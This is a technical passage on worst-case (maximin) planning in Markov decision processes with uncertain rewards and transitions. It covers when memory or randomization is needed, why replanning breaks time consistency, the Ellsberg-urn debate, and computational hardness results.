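A clock is enough in that example because the number of stays determines all the rewards. In general, the agent has to track the rewards it has accrued. Suppose the agent first receives a reward vector of (1, 0) or (0, 1) with equal probability, then chooses one of these two vectors itself, without discounting. An agent that remembers the first vector chooses the other one and always ends with (1, 1), so its average minimum is 1. An agent that doesn't remember ends with (1, 1) only half the time, so its average minimum is 1/2. On the first criterion, an agent without memory does as well as one with memory by tossing a coin, since its expected return vector is (1, 1). The agent can track its rewards without observing them, because it can compute them for each reward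 function from the states and actions.

The ordinary Bellman equation fails for this criterion too, but adding the accrued vector c to the state repairs it. For an episode of H steps,

$$V_t(s,c)=\max_a\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V_{t+1}\big(s',\,c+\gamma^t r(s,a)\big),\qquad V_H(s,c)=\min_i c_i$$

where r(s,a) is the vector of rewards under all the reward functions. The price is a much larger state space. With three reward functions that pay 0 or 1, no discounting and 100 steps, there can be about a million accrued vectors for each original state, and with discounting almost every path may have its own.

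The tree search method in *Monte Carlo Tree Search Algorithms for Risk-Aware and Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) avoids listing them all. It simulates possible futures from the current state, adds the rewards already received to each simulated total, and only then applies the nonlinear function. *AETDICE* (2026) develops an offline method, which learns from a fixed set of recorded data. It covers both criteria in problems of limited length. Research on the second criterion is relatively young. According to *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021), researchers in multi-objective reinforcement learning usually used the first criterion, while game theorists mostly used the second.

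*Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* (2021) recommends the first criterion when a user benefits from many runs of a policy, and the second when the benefit depends on a single run. *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (2024) illustrates the second case with a patient who must weigh a cure against side effects when choosing a treatment, and who cares about their own outcome rather than the average over patients.

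That argument is convincing when all the reward functions matter at once, as cure and side effects do. It is weaker when exactly one of them is right and nobody knows which. The right reward function does not depend on an episode's random outcomes, so an adversary who picks the reward function after seeing those outcomes is stronger than the uncertainty warrants.

A third option is to take the minimum at every step. *It's a matter of timescale* (2026) recommends scalarizing the rewards at each step when their immediate combination matters, for instance to penalize dangerous moments. The result is an ordinary MDP in which each action's reward is the lowest that any reward function assigns to it, so some stationary deterministic policy is optimal. In the stay-or-go example the lowest reward is always 0, so every policy scores 0.

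### Transitions that differ between the models

In the two-model example that Grand-Clément uses to compare policy classes, the agent can leave only by taking a1 in the first model, for a return of 1, and only by taking a2 in the second, for a return of 4. The discount factor is 1/2. A stationary policy that takes a1 with probability x earns 2x/(1 + x) in the first model and 8(1 − x)/(2 − x) in the second. The first return rises with x and the second falls, so the worst case is best when they are equal, which gives 3x² + 2x − 4 = 0, or x ≈ 0.869. Both returns are then about 0.93.

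Taking a1 first and a2 afterwards guarantees 1, which is optimal, because no policy earns more than 1 in the first model.

A clock is enough here because an agent that is still waiting after trying a1 must be in the second model. In Grand-Clément's other example, where the agent alternates between s₀ and either a good or a bad state, a clock does not help. The agent is back in s₀ at every second step whichever model is right, so it has to remember which state its first action led to.

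Wang, Si and colleagues (2025), in *On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning*, trace such failures to the agent's ability to learn about the adversary. They study when the robust Bellman equation gives the correct value if the agent and the adversary can each use the full history, only the time and current state, or only the current state. If the set of transition probabilities is convex and rectangular and the agent may randomize, the equation is correct in all nine combinations, and a stationary policy is optimal. If the set is rectangular but not convex, the equation can fail when the agent uses the time or the history and the adversary fixes its choice once.

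Grand-Clément's two-model sets are of this last kind, and memory no longer helps once they are made convex, as with visible rewards. Suppose a1 lets the agent leave with probability p and a2 with probability 1 − p, where p can take any value between 0 and 1. At p ≈ 0.869, even an agent that knows p earns at most 0.93. Memory doesn't help this agent, because the next state depends only on its current action and a known probability.

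When the set contains only a few distinct models, Wang and colleagues propose a history-dependent policy that explores, estimates the transitions and then exploits them. They prove that it approaches the optimum as 1/(1 − γ) grows. The alternating example shows why a long horizon helps. The single trial reduces the return by γ/2, at most half a unit, compared with knowing the model, while the total return grows from 4.74 at γ = 0.9 to about 50 at γ = 0.99.

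The table compares the best worst-case value that a stationary policy can achieve with the best that a policy with the necessary memory or clock can achieve. For the per-episode criterion, the values are average minimums instead of worst cases. In cases that forbid randomizing, both policies are deterministic.

| Assumption dropped | Policy class needed | Example | Stationary | Needed class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
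| Rewards are hidden | History-dependent, with rewards in the history | Coin | 5 | 9.5 |
| | | Stay or go | 6.43 | 10 |
| The agent may randomize | Deterministic with a clock, or with memory of chance events | Coin | 0 | 5 |
| | | Stay or go | 0 | 6.28 |
| Rewards are discounted | Randomized, with a clock or one bit of memory | Stay or go, average reward | 0 | 0.67 |
| Expectation comes before the minimum | Deterministic, tracking accrued rewards | Stay or go | 3.04 | 6.28 |
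| | | Two reward vectors | 0.5 | 1 |
| All models share the same transitions | History-dependent; a clock is sometimes enough | Leave or wait | 0.93 | 1 |
| | | Good or bad state | 2.37 | 4.29 |

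## Why replanning midway undoes a worst-case plan

When rewards are hidden and transitions are known, the maximin policy needs no memory if the agent plans once and follows that plan. An agent that re-solves the maximin problem partway through, from its current state, may choose a different plan even though it has learned nothing about the reward function. A criterion is time consistent if a plan that is optimal at the start is still optimal when the agent reconsiders it later. Maximizing the return under a single reward function is time consistent, but maximin over a coupled reward set often is not.

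### An example with two branches

The agent moves to state L or state R with equal probability. It makes one choice there, and the process ends. Each pair gives the undiscounted rewards under r1 and r2.

| State | Bold action | Safe action |
|---|---|---|
| L | (4, 0) | (1, 1) |
| R | (0, 4) | (1, 1) |

Suppose the agent plans to act boldly with probability p at L and q at R. Its return is 1 + (3p − q)/2 under r1 and 1 + (3q − p)/2 under r2. The two returns add up to 2 + p + q, which is at most 4, so the lower one is at most 2. The lower return equals 2 only when p = q = 1, so the maximin policy is to act boldly in both states, which guarantees a return of 2.

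Suppose the agent applies maximin again when it arrives at L. Acting boldly with probability p earns 1 + 3p under r1 and 1 − p under r2. The worst case is 1 − p, so the agent plays safe. At R it plays safe for the same reason. Its return vector is then (1, 1) instead of the original plan's (2, 2), so replanning lowers its return by 1 under either reward function.

At the start, the bold action at R makes up for the risk of the bold action at L. Once the agent is at L, it can no longer reach R, so it considers only the possible reward of 0. Its evidence about the reward function has not changed, because the agent reaches L with probability 1/2 under both r1 and r2.

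The loss from replanning has no upper limit. If the bold actions gave a reward of M instead of 4, the plan would guarantee M/2, but the replanning agent would still get 1. The loss shrinks if one branch is much more likely than the other. If the agent reaches L with probability 0.9, the maximin policy always takes the bold action at R but takes it only one time in nine at L, and it guarantees 1.2.

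An agent that foresees its own replanning behaves oddly in other ways. Suppose it could take a sure 1.5 under both reward functions before chance moves. If it expects to carry out its plan, it declines because the plan guarantees 2, but then it replans and gets 1. If it knows that it will replan, it accepts the 1.5, even though following the plan would guarantee 2. It would also give up as much as 1 unit of reward to avoid seeing its state, even if it could see it without giving up any reward. If it had to choose between bold and safe without seeing its state, it would act boldly and guarantee 2.

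Minimax regret has the same problem in a milder form. At the start, the best return is 2.5 under either reward function, so the bold plan has a regret of 0.5. On arrival at L, the best returns are 4 and 1, and acting boldly with probability p has regrets of 3(1 − p) and p. The larger regret is smallest at p = 3/4, where the two are equal. An agent that replans this way in both states earns 1.75 under either reward function, which raises its regret measured from the start from 0.5 to 0.75.

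Replanning can make a constrained problem impossible to solve. Suppose the agent maximizes its return under r1 subject to a return of at least 2 under r2. The best plan is again to act boldly in both states. If the agent reimposes the constraint at L, no policy satisfies it, since no action there earns more than 1 under r2. If it reimposes the constraint at R, it acts boldly only a third of the time, which is just enough to earn 2 under r2.

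### The best action depends on the starting point

Replanning amounts to solving the original problem with a new start distribution that puts all the probability on the current state. When the reward function is known, this makes no difference, because one policy is optimal from every start. Grand-Clément calls such a policy uniformly optimal and compares it to a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which players choose well even in parts of the game that they never reach.

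When rewards are uncertain, a uniformly optimal policy, meaning one that is optimal for every starting distribution, may not exist. In his example, one unknown number t determines the rewards in both s0 and s1. An agent that starts in either state with equal probability should take the risky action a2 with probability 1/2 in s1, but an agent that is certain to start in s1 should take a1, because a2 could give a reward of −1.

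In general, let p be the probability of starting in s0. As long as p is at most 2/3, the maximin policy takes a2 in s1 with probability p/(2(1 − p)), and the maximin value is p/2:

| Probability of starting in s0 | Probability of a2 in s1 | Maximin value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/4 | 1/6 | 1/8 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 2/3 | 1 | 1/3 |

The right action in s1 therefore depends on how likely the agent was to be in another state. A maximin policy for one start distribution may not be maximin for another.

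### Tossing the coin again

Replanning does not change the stationary maximin policy for the stay-or-go example. An agent that is still in s faces the original problem again, so it again stays with probability 18/19. But the agent can also reach the maximin value by tossing a biased coin once at the start, staying forever with probability 9/14 and going at once with probability 5/14. If the toss selects staying forever, that plan now has a worst case of 0, while a fresh toss has a worst-case expected value of 6.43, so a replanning agent tosses again.

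If it tosses again at every step, it leaves with probability 5/14 each time, and its discounted number of stays is

$$\frac{9/14}{1-0.9\times 9/14}\approx 1.53$$

Its worst-case return is therefore 1.53, although each of its plans had a worst-case return of 6.43. In the coin example, however, tossing again does no harm, because one toss and repeated tosses have the same occupancy measure.

An agent that cannot randomize does even worse. Its best plan in the stay-or-go example is to stay ten times and then go, which guarantees 6.28. If it replans after each step, it is back in s after every stay and makes the same plan again, so it never goes and earns 0 under r2.

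This agent could avoid the problem by counting the rewards from its first step. Having earned (1, 0), it would choose the continuation with the highest worst-case total return, which is nine more stays. But counting past rewards is not enough in the L-or-R example, because the agent has earned nothing when it arrives and needs to know what it would have earned in the other state.

### What the Bellman recursion computes

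The robust Bellman recursion avoids inconsistency by building replanning into the calculation, since it takes the worst case separately in each state:

$$v(s)=\max_{\pi(\cdot\mid s)}\ \min_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\ \sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')\Big]$$

At each state s, the recursion uses only the rewards that the reward set allows in s. A coupled set and its rectangular hull allow the same rewards in each state considered separately, so they give the same equation and the same solution. The recursion on a coupled set therefore gives the value for the hull, as Gadot and colleagues prove.

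In the L-or-R example, the recursion gives a value of 1 at L, at R and at the start. Besides r1 and r2, the hull contains a reward function that gives 4 for the bold action in both states and another that gives 0 for it in both states. Because of the second, the bold action has a worst-case reward of 0 over the hull, so the maximin policy is to play safe. An agent that plans against the hull acts as if an adversary could choose between r1 and r2 after seeing which state the agent had reached by chance.

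The replanning agent also gets 1 in this example, but replanning can do worse than planning against the hull. Suppose that in the stay-or-go example the agent can also quit in s for a total return of 5 under both reward functions. Quitting is then the best action against the hull, and it earns 5. The maximin value is still 6.43, so an agent that replans with a single coin toss each time never quits, and its worst case is 1.53. A policy planned against the hull always earns at least the value computed for it, because the hull contains every reward function in the original set, but repeated replanning has no such guarantee.

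The recursion is correct when a single member of the uncertainty set gives the worst case in every state. In the L-or-R example, r2 is the worst reward function for the bold action at L and r1 is the worst at R, so no member is the worst in both. *Tractable Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, Si and Wang, 2024) calls this condition simultaneous solvability and studies it for uncertain transition probabilities. It shows that a recursion evaluates policies correctly for all rewards only if the set is rectangular by state or by state-action pair. Strictly, only the set's convex hull has to be rectangular. Grand-Clément's notes give an example with four sets of transition probabilities that form the corners of a square. Adding the centre makes the set non-rectangular, but the recursion remains correct because the centre is never the only worst case.

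Grand-Clément and colleagues also examined several models of transition uncertainty proposed as less cautious alternatives to rectangular sets. If rewards do not depend on the next state, a policy's worst-case value in each model equals its worst-case value over the smallest rectangular set containing that model. These models are therefore easy to solve only because they are equivalent to rectangular ones.

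Giving up the recursion has a different drawback when only the rewards are uncertain. The linear program still finds the maximin policy, but the agent is no longer guaranteed to agree with its plan later.

### Four ways to deal with the problem

The simplest remedy is for the agent to commit to the policy it computed at the start and never solve the problem again. This preserves the full guarantee and needs no extra memory, but at L the agent must then take an action with a worst case of 0 when another action guarantees 1. Judged on its own, that decision looks like a mistake by the agent's own criterion.

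The agent also has to keep its commitment in every branch. If it acts boldly at L but would have played safe at R, its return vector is (2.5, 0.5). The worst case of 0.5 is lower than the 1 it would get by replanning in both states, so a supervisor who overrides the plan in only one state lowers the worst case more than one who overrides it in both.

A second option is to accept the rectangular hull and plan against it from the start. The agent is then time consistent and can use standard algorithms, but the maximin value falls by 1 in the L-or-R example and by the entire 6.43 in the stay-or-go example. This loss is reasonable if separate sources of error affect the rewards in each state, because the hull is then close to the true reward set. It is harder to justify if a single unknown fact determines the rewards everywhere, since the hull then contains reward functions that nobody thinks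 possible.

The agent can instead compute the least-favourable weights at the start and maximize the weighted average of the reward functions from then on. This makes the problem an ordinary MDP, which is time consistent. In the L-or-R example, any weight on r1 between 1/4 and 3/4 is least favourable. With equal weights, the bold action is worth 2 in each state and the safe action 1, so the agent takes the bold action in both and keeps its guarantee of 2.

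A replanning agent in effect recomputes these weights. At L, any weight on r1 of at most 1/4 is least favourable, so an agent that started with equal weights now treats r2 as at least three times as likely as r1. Bayes' rule would leave the weights unchanged, because reaching L was equally likely under both reward functions.

Fixed weights do not determine which policy to follow in a tie, and in the stay-or-go example every policy ties. Storing the maximin policy along with the weights resolves this. That policy is optimal for the weighted average from the start, so it is also optimal for that average in every state it reaches. An agent that adopts the weights as its beliefs therefore never expects to gain by departing from the stored policy.

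The last remedy is to replan, but with a record of the returns that the plan earns elsewhere. Let ρ be the discounted probability, under the plan, of everything that has happened so far, and let cᵢ be the part of the plan's return under rᵢ that comes from anywhere other than the current continuation. This includes rewards along the way and returns on branches that the agent did not take. The agent then solves

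$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_i\ \big[\,c_i+\rho\,V_i^{\pi}(s)\,\big]$$

where Vᵢ is the return from the current state s under rᵢ. The original plan always solves this problem, because a better continuation would improve the whole plan, which was already optimal. When the agent moves on to state s′, the probability becomes ρ′ and the new record is cᵢ + ρVᵢ(s) − ρ′Vᵢ(s′), with both returns computed under the plan.

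At L, ρ is 1/2 and the record is (0, 2), half of what the bold action earns at R. Acting boldly gives a total of (2, 2) and playing safe gives (0.5, 2.5), so the agent acts boldly. In the stay-or-go example, an agent whose coin toss came up "stay forever" has a record of (0, 6.43) from the other outcome of the toss. With that record, staying forever is the best choice, so the agent has no reason to toss again.

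This method lets the agent respond to new options, but sometimes in surprising ways. Suppose an action worth (3, 3) unexpectedly becomes available at L. An agent that applied maximin on arrival would take it. With the record, the totals are (1.5, 3.5), whose minimum is below 2, so the agent rejects a guaranteed 3 for an action that may yield nothing. The record is also valid only if the agent would have acted boldly at R. If it would have played safe there, the record should be (0.5, 0.5), and playing safe is best at L.

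| Method | Guarantee, L or R | Guarantee, stay or go | What the agent must store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replanning on arrival | 1 | 1.53 with one toss per plan | Nothing |
| Commitment | 2 | 6.43 | The policy |
| Planning against the hull | 1 | 0 | The policy |
| Fixed weights | 2 with equal weights | Between 0 and 6.43, depending on how the agent breaks ties | One weight per reward function |
| Carrying returns forward | 2 | 6.43 | One return per reward function, and ρ |

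### The dispute in decision theory

Economists have debated the same problem in a more general setting. In the maxmin expected utility model of Gilboa and Schmeidler, an agent has a set of probability distributions, or priors, and ranks its options by their lowest expected utility over the set. Worst-case planning over reward functions fits this model if each prior assigns weights to the reward functions. The debate is about dynamic consistency, which requires the agent to carry out its plans, and consequentialism, which requires it to consider only what can still happen when deciding. In the L-or-R example, dynamic consistency favours the bold action at L and consequentialism the safe one.

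A long-standing argument holds that an agent that satisfies both principles must maximize expected utility under a single prior, and that this counts against worst-case criteria. Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, defended other criteria by rejecting consequentialism. On this view, a risk still matters after it has failed to materialize, because the agent has already borne it. The agent at L ran the risk of ending up at R, so what it would have earned there still counts towards its choice. Carrying returns forward implements this idea.

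The standard test case is Ellsberg's urn. In the version in Hanany and Klibanoff's *Updating preferences with multiple priors* (2007), the urn holds 120 balls, of which 40 are black and the other 80 are red or yellow in unknown proportions. Most people would rather bet on black than on red, because they know the chance of black. But they would rather bet on "red or yellow" than on "black or yellow", because they know that the chance of "red or yellow" is 2/3. Now suppose that someone draws a ball and reveals only whether it is yellow, and the agent chooses between black and red after hearing that it is not. From that point on, the two problems are identical, so an agent that follows consequentialism must choose the same colour in both, whatever it planned.

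Hanany and Klibanoff work this through with priors that put the probability of red between 1/4 and 5/12. At the start, the agent plans to choose red if yellow also pays, because "red or yellow" is worth 2/3 in the worst case and "black or yellow" only 7/12. If it updates every prior by Bayes' rule when it hears that the ball is not yellow, the probability of black is between 4/9 and 4/7. In the worst case, black is then worth 4/9 and red 3/7, so the agent abandons its plan and chooses black.

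Epstein and Schneider (2002), in *Recursive Multiple-Priors*, keep both principles and restrict the set of priors. They prove that, under their axioms, an agent that evaluates options by their worst case is dynamically consistent exactly when its set of priors is rectangular and it updates each prior by Bayes' rule. Any non-rectangular set is contained in a smallest rectangular set, which they regard as the enlargement needed for backward induction. They distinguish the probability laws that the agent considers possible from the larger set that represents its preferences, so the enlarged set can include priors that the agent doesn't consider possible.

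Epstein and Schneider acknowledge that enlarging the set does not suit the urn. With Hanany and Klibanoff's numbers, the bet on "red or yellow" is worth 4/7 under the enlarged set, although its chance of winning is known to be 2/3, and the bet on "black or yellow" is worth 7/12. The agent is now consistent, but it no longer has the preference that the model was meant to explain. They argue that rectangular sets are natural in many other problems, where the agent is uncertain about the next step, such as a random walk in which the probability of moving up lies in a known interval at every step.

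Hanany and Klibanoff keep the original set of priors and the plan but change how the agent updates. After learning something, the agent applies Bayes' rule to only some of its priors, chosen so that the plan remains optimal among the options that match it in the cases now ruled out. In the urn problem, the probability of black given "not yellow" can range from 1/2 to 4/7 if yellow pays nothing and from 4/9 to 1/2 if yellow pays, so a single value of 1/2 would work for both. If we add a third option that pays 19/36 on either black or red, no single value works for both, because the largest allowed ranges become 19/36 to 4/7 and 4/9 to 17/36, which do not overlap.

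The same rule removes the agent's reason to abandon the plan in the L-or-R example. An agent that arrives at L drops every weight on r1 below 1/4, and one that arrives at R drops every weight above 3/4. The bold action is then as good as the safe one in the worst case. One objection is that the agent has no evidence against the weights it drops. It drops them because of what it planned to do in a state it never reached, and it would drop others if its options or its plan were different.

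Hanany, Klibanoff and Marom (2011) give algorithms for such rules in *Dynamically Consistent Updating of Multiple Prior Beliefs* and describe the algorithms as easy to implement. *Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences* extends the approach to other criteria, including minimax regret with several priors.

How strongly these arguments apply to worst-case planning depends on whether the agent can commit to a plan. Epstein and Schneider assume that it cannot fully commit, and add that without dynamic consistency one needs another explanation of how the conflict between the agent's earlier and later preferences is resolved. A program that runs a stored policy can easily commit to it, so this reason for accepting the rectangular hull does not apply to such a program. It does apply to a system that replans at each step or whose operators can change the policy partway through.

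## Which versions of the problem are computationally hard

If the transitions are known, a linear program can compute a maximin policy even for coupled (non-rectangular) reward sets. The problem is tractable for every reward set over which one can minimize linear functions efficiently, whatever its shape. Coupling alone therefore does not make planning NP-hard, although it is common to read that planning with non-rectangular sets is NP-hard. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular $L_p$ Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), for instance, presents rewards bounded by a norm as a very specific exception to the hardness result, but the exception includes all the reward sets described above.

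A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would yield fast algorithms for thousands of other problems for which nobody has found one. Here "fast" means that the running time grows only polynomially with the size of the input. Most researchers therefore expect any exact algorithm for an NP-hard problem to take impractically long on some inputs, though not necessarily all.

### Why coupling hurts with transitions but not with rewards

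Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem proved in 2013 that finding the worst case of a fixed policy is NP-hard when the transition probabilities lie in a general convex set. *Robust Deterministic Policies for Markov Decision Processes under Budgeted Uncertainty* (Wu, Demeulemeester and Matuschke, 2024) explains that the proof uses the description of the uncertainty set to encode an integer program, which asks for a list of zeros and ones that satisfies given linear inequalities. The structure of the MDP then forces the unknowns to be 0 or 1.

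A simplified version needs only a few states for each unknown. Suppose the agent knows that the probabilities q₁, …, qₙ lie between 0 and 1 and satisfy some linear inequalities. Chance picks one index i, each with probability 1/n. The process then makes two moves, the first of which succeeds with probability qᵢ and the second with probability 1 − qᵢ. The agent earns 1 if both succeed. Before discounting, its expected reward is

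$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i q_i(1-q_i)$$

which is 0 exactly when every qᵢ is 0 or 1. The worst case is therefore 0 if the integer program has a solution, and positive if it has none. The agent in this example has no decisions to make, so the whole difficulty lies in evaluating a policy.

Unknown rewards cannot produce such a product, because the return of a fixed policy is linear in them.

The problem can be hard when there is no efficient way to minimize linear functions over the reward set. For example, if the set consists of all reward functions whose entries are 0 or 1 and satisfy some inequalities, then finding a policy's worst case means solving an integer program, and the problem is hard even with known transitions. Linear functions can be minimized efficiently over a polytope described by its inequalities, a ball around a nominal reward function, or a short list of reward functions.

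### A budget of deviations

*Lightning Does Not Strike Twice*, by Mannor, Mebel and Xu, studies a coupled uncertainty set in which at most D states can deviate from their nominal parameters, each within its own set. With D = 0, the uncertainty set contains only the nominal model. When D equals the number of states, the uncertainty set is rectangular.

A probability bound justifies the budget D, the maximum number of deviating states the agent plans for. If each of 100 states deviates independently with probability 5%, the bound gives at least a 95% chance that no more than 11 deviate, so planning for D = 11 protects the agent with at least that probability. A rectangular set would make the agent plan for all 100 states deviating at once. The bound assumes independence, so it would not hold if a single error affected many states together.

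If only the rewards can deviate, Mannor, Mebel and Xu prove that a maximin policy, randomized if necessary, takes polynomial time to find, provided one can minimize linear functions over each state's set. Listing the possible reward functions would be hopeless, since there are about 1.7 × 10¹³ ways to choose 10 deviating states out of 100. But for a fixed policy the adversary's best choice is simple, as Wu and colleagues point out. Let ℓ(s) be the largest amount by which changing the rewards in state s can lower the return. The adversary ranks the states by ℓ(s) and takes the top D. The total of the D largest losses equals

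$$\min_{z\ge 0}\Big[Dz+\sum_s \max\{\ell(s)-z,\,0\}\Big]$$

so the agent can add z and one more unknown per state to its linear program and subtract this expression from the nominal return. If each state has a single alternative set of rewards, this adds only one inequality per state, in place of trillions.

*Lightning Does Not Strike Twice* shows that solving the same model becomes NP-hard if transition probabilities can also deviate, even when each state's uncertainty set is just a line segment between two points. This holds for history-dependent, time-dependent and deterministic policies.

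Mannor, Mebel and Xu recover tractability by making the adversary stronger. In their adaptive version, the adversary decides at each step whether to deviate, knowing the current state and action, and the agent sees each deviation afterwards. The budget now limits the number of steps with a deviation. For a problem of T steps, let v_t(s,d) be the value at step t in state s with d deviations left. Then

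$$v_t(s,d)=\max_a\ \min\big\{N_t(s,a,d),\ W_t(s,a,d-1)\big\}$$

Here N is the immediate reward plus the expected value of the next state under the nominal parameters, with all d deviations still available. W is the lowest value the same sum can take if the adversary deviates now, which requires d ≥ 1 and leaves d − 1 deviations. Working backwards from the last step solves the problem because the remaining budget is now part of the state.

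An adaptive adversary makes the optimal policy more cautious, as a variant of the L-or-R example shows. Suppose the bold action nominally earns 4 in both states, but its reward may drop to 0 in at most one of them. An adversary that must choose the state in advance can cancel only one of the two rewards, so acting boldly in both states guarantees 2. An adaptive adversary waits to see which state the agent reaches and cancels the reward there, so the agent plays safe and gets 1. In this example, limiting the adaptive adversary to one deviation gives the agent no better guarantee than the rectangular hull would.

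### Deterministic policies

With uncertain rewards, the problem becomes computationally hard again if the agent may not randomize. Wu and colleagues give several reasons to rule out randomizing. For example, pedestrians would struggle to predict a car that reacts differently to identical situations, and a factory may be unable to change its layout once it has chosen one.

In the budgeted model with rewards only in terminal states, finding the best deterministic policy is strongly NP-hard, even with two periods and a single terminal reward that may deviate. This means that the problem stays hard when all the numbers in the input are small. The proof is a reduction from the problem of deciding whether 3n whole numbers with total nB can be divided into n groups that each add up to B.

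In the corresponding MDP, one of the numbers is drawn with probability proportional to its size, and the agent sends it to one of n boxes. Every box gives a reward of 1, but the adversary may set one box's reward to 0. The worst-case reward is 1 minus the probability of the box the number is most likely to land in, so it reaches 1 − 1/n exactly when the numbers sent to each box have the same sum.

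Suppose the numbers 7, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1 must be divided between two boxes. The box that receives the 7 has a probability of at least 7/12, so no deterministic policy guarantees more than 5/12. A randomized policy that sends each number to either box with probability 1/2 guarantees 1/2, without searching for an even split.

Memory does not help here, since the agent makes only one real decision and can infer everything that has happened from its current state. The problem is therefore also hard for history-dependent deterministic policies.

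With more periods and a larger budget, even rough approximation is hard. Wu and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best deterministic policy's worst-case value. This result concerns policies that depend only on the current state. The proof uses the problem of deciding whether a directed graph has paths from several starting points to their respective destinations, with no two paths sharing a vertex.

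The agent begins at start i with probability proportional to εⁱ, for some small ε, and destination i gives a reward inversely proportional to εⁱ. With suitable scaling, if the agent always travels from start i to destination i, every destination contributes 1 to the expected reward. The adversary can cancel all but one of the rewards, so the worst-case value is the smallest contribution from any destination.

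A deterministic policy of this kind takes the same exit from a junction every time, so two routes that meet cannot separate again. The agent can guarantee a value of 1 if separate routes exist, but otherwise every policy leaves some destination worth at most ε. With ε set below 0.01, an algorithm that guaranteed 1% of the optimum would therefore solve the street puzzle.

An agent that remembers its starting point guarantees a value of 1 as long as each start has a route to its destination, even if the routes cross. A stationary agent that randomizes at the crossings also guarantees this, because it can match the discounted totals of the agent with memory. Both can outperform the best memoryless deterministic agent by a factor as large as 1/ε.

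### An approximation for two periods

Wu and colleagues give an approximation algorithm for problems with two periods where one reward can deviate from its nominal value. The algorithm computes two policies and keeps the better one. For any small ε, it runs in polynomial time, and the policy it keeps has a worst-case reward of at least 1/(5 + ε) of the best that any deterministic policy can achieve.

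If the optimal policy has a large loss, the adversary's target must be worth a lot. The algorithm tries every combination of a target terminal state and a loss from a range of values. For each, it looks for a policy that earns at least that much at the target and as much as possible elsewhere. Whichever reward the adversary cancels, the policy keeps one of these two amounts. Finding this policy is a version of the knapsack problem, which has fast, nearly exact algorithms.

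If the optimal policy has a small loss, the algorithm instead caps the reward that may accumulate at any one terminal state. It solves a relaxed assignment problem and rounds the solution, after which the reward at a terminal state can reach twice the cap. Up to small error terms, the resulting policy guarantees at least half the optimal policy's nominal reward minus twice its loss.

The factor of 5 comes from balancing the two cases. Let the optimal worst case be 1 and the loss be L, so that the nominal reward is 1 + L. The knapsack policy guarantees about L when L is below 1, and the assignment policy guarantees about 1/2 − 3L/2. These are equal at L = 1/5, where each policy guarantees about a fifth of the optimum.

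Wu and colleagues show that extending the guarantee to two periods with any number of deviations would also give a long-sought constant-factor approximation for the Santa Claus problem, in which one distributes presents so that the least happy child is as happy as possible. It is also unknown whether a constant-factor algorithm exists for many periods and a fixed number of deviating rewards.

Deterministic planning is even harder when transitions are uncertain. If two transitions may deviate, one can evaluate a policy by trying every pair. But Wu and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether any policy has a worst case above 0, so approximating the best worst case within any factor is also NP-hard.

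When the budget is part of the input, the problem is Σ₂ᵖ-hard. The class NP contains questions of the form "is there a choice that works?", while Σ₂ᵖ also contains questions of the form "is there a choice that works against every response?" Integer programs of reasonable size can express only NP questions. So unless NP = Σ₂ᵖ, nobody can rewrite the planning problem as such a program and solve it with a standard solver, as Wu and colleagues do for their two-period problem with uncertain rewards.

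### Uncertain rewards and transitions together

Allowing randomized policies does not make the problem easier if evaluating a policy is already hard. Evaluation can be hard when both rewards and transitions are uncertain, even if the uncertainty set is rectangular by state. Grand-Clément proves this by a reduction from Clique, the problem of deciding whether a network contains k points that are all connected to one another.

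1. Take a network with n points, and let A be the table whose entry is 1 for connected pairs and 0 for all others.
2. Build an MDP with a start state and one state for each point. There is one action, and the process ends after one move.
3. The adversary picks a probability distribution x over the points. The process moves to point j with probability xⱼ, and the reward for that move is −(Ax)ⱼ, minus the total probability of the points connected to j.
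4. The return is the sum of each probability times its reward, which is −xᵀAx.
5. By a theorem of Motzkin and Straus, the largest possible value of xᵀAx is 1 − 1/ω, where ω is the size of the largest clique.

The worst case is therefore −1 + 1/ω, so deciding whether it is at most −1 + 1/k is equivalent to deciding whether the graph has a clique of k points. For example, if the graph has three points that are all connected, the adversary gives each a probability of 1/3. The six ordered pairs contribute 1/9 each, so xᵀAx = 2/3 and the return is −2/3. If we remove one connection, the largest clique has two points and the worst case rises to −1/2.

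This MDP has uncertainty only at the start state, so the uncertainty set is rectangular by state. It is also a convex polytope. If the adversary could vary only x or only the rewards, the return would be linear in what it controlled, and the worst case would be easy to find. The problem is difficult because the adversary controls both, and the return depends on their product.

That product disappears if rewards do not depend on the next state. The usual Bellman methods then work for convex compact sets that are rectangular by state, even if rewards and transitions constrain each other within a state. Grand-Clément notes that most papers on the combined problem make this assumption, which is more restrictive than it may seem.

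The reduction appears in a 2026 preprint whose author credits ChatGPT with finding the proof. The argument adds only a few lines to a standard theorem, so a reader can check it by hand, and the steps above are correct.

### Minimax regret over a polytope

Changing the criterion to minimax regret can also make the problem hard, even when only the rewards are uncertain. The minimax-regret policy can still be computed with a linear program if the reward functions are given as a list, but Xu and Mannor proved in *Parametric Regret in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (2009) that computing it is NP-hard in general.

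A small construction shows where the hardness comes from when inequalities describe the reward set. Suppose we want to colour n points red or blue so that no triple on a given list is all one colour, which is NP-hard. Let the agent start in one of n states with equal probability and choose once between two actions, whose rewards in state s are xₛ and −xₛ. It knows only that each xₛ is between −1 and 1 and that, for each listed triple, the sum of the three values is also between −1 and 1. These constraints define a polytope, and the valid colourings correspond to its points whose coordinates are all 1 or −1.

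An agent that knew x would earn |xₛ| in each state s. Choosing each action with probability 1/2 earns 0 in expectation, so its regret is the average of |xₛ| over the states. No policy has a smaller maximum regret, because the polytope contains −x whenever it contains x, and any policy's regrets under x and −x average to this same number. The minimax regret is therefore the largest value of this average over the polytope, and it equals 1 exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

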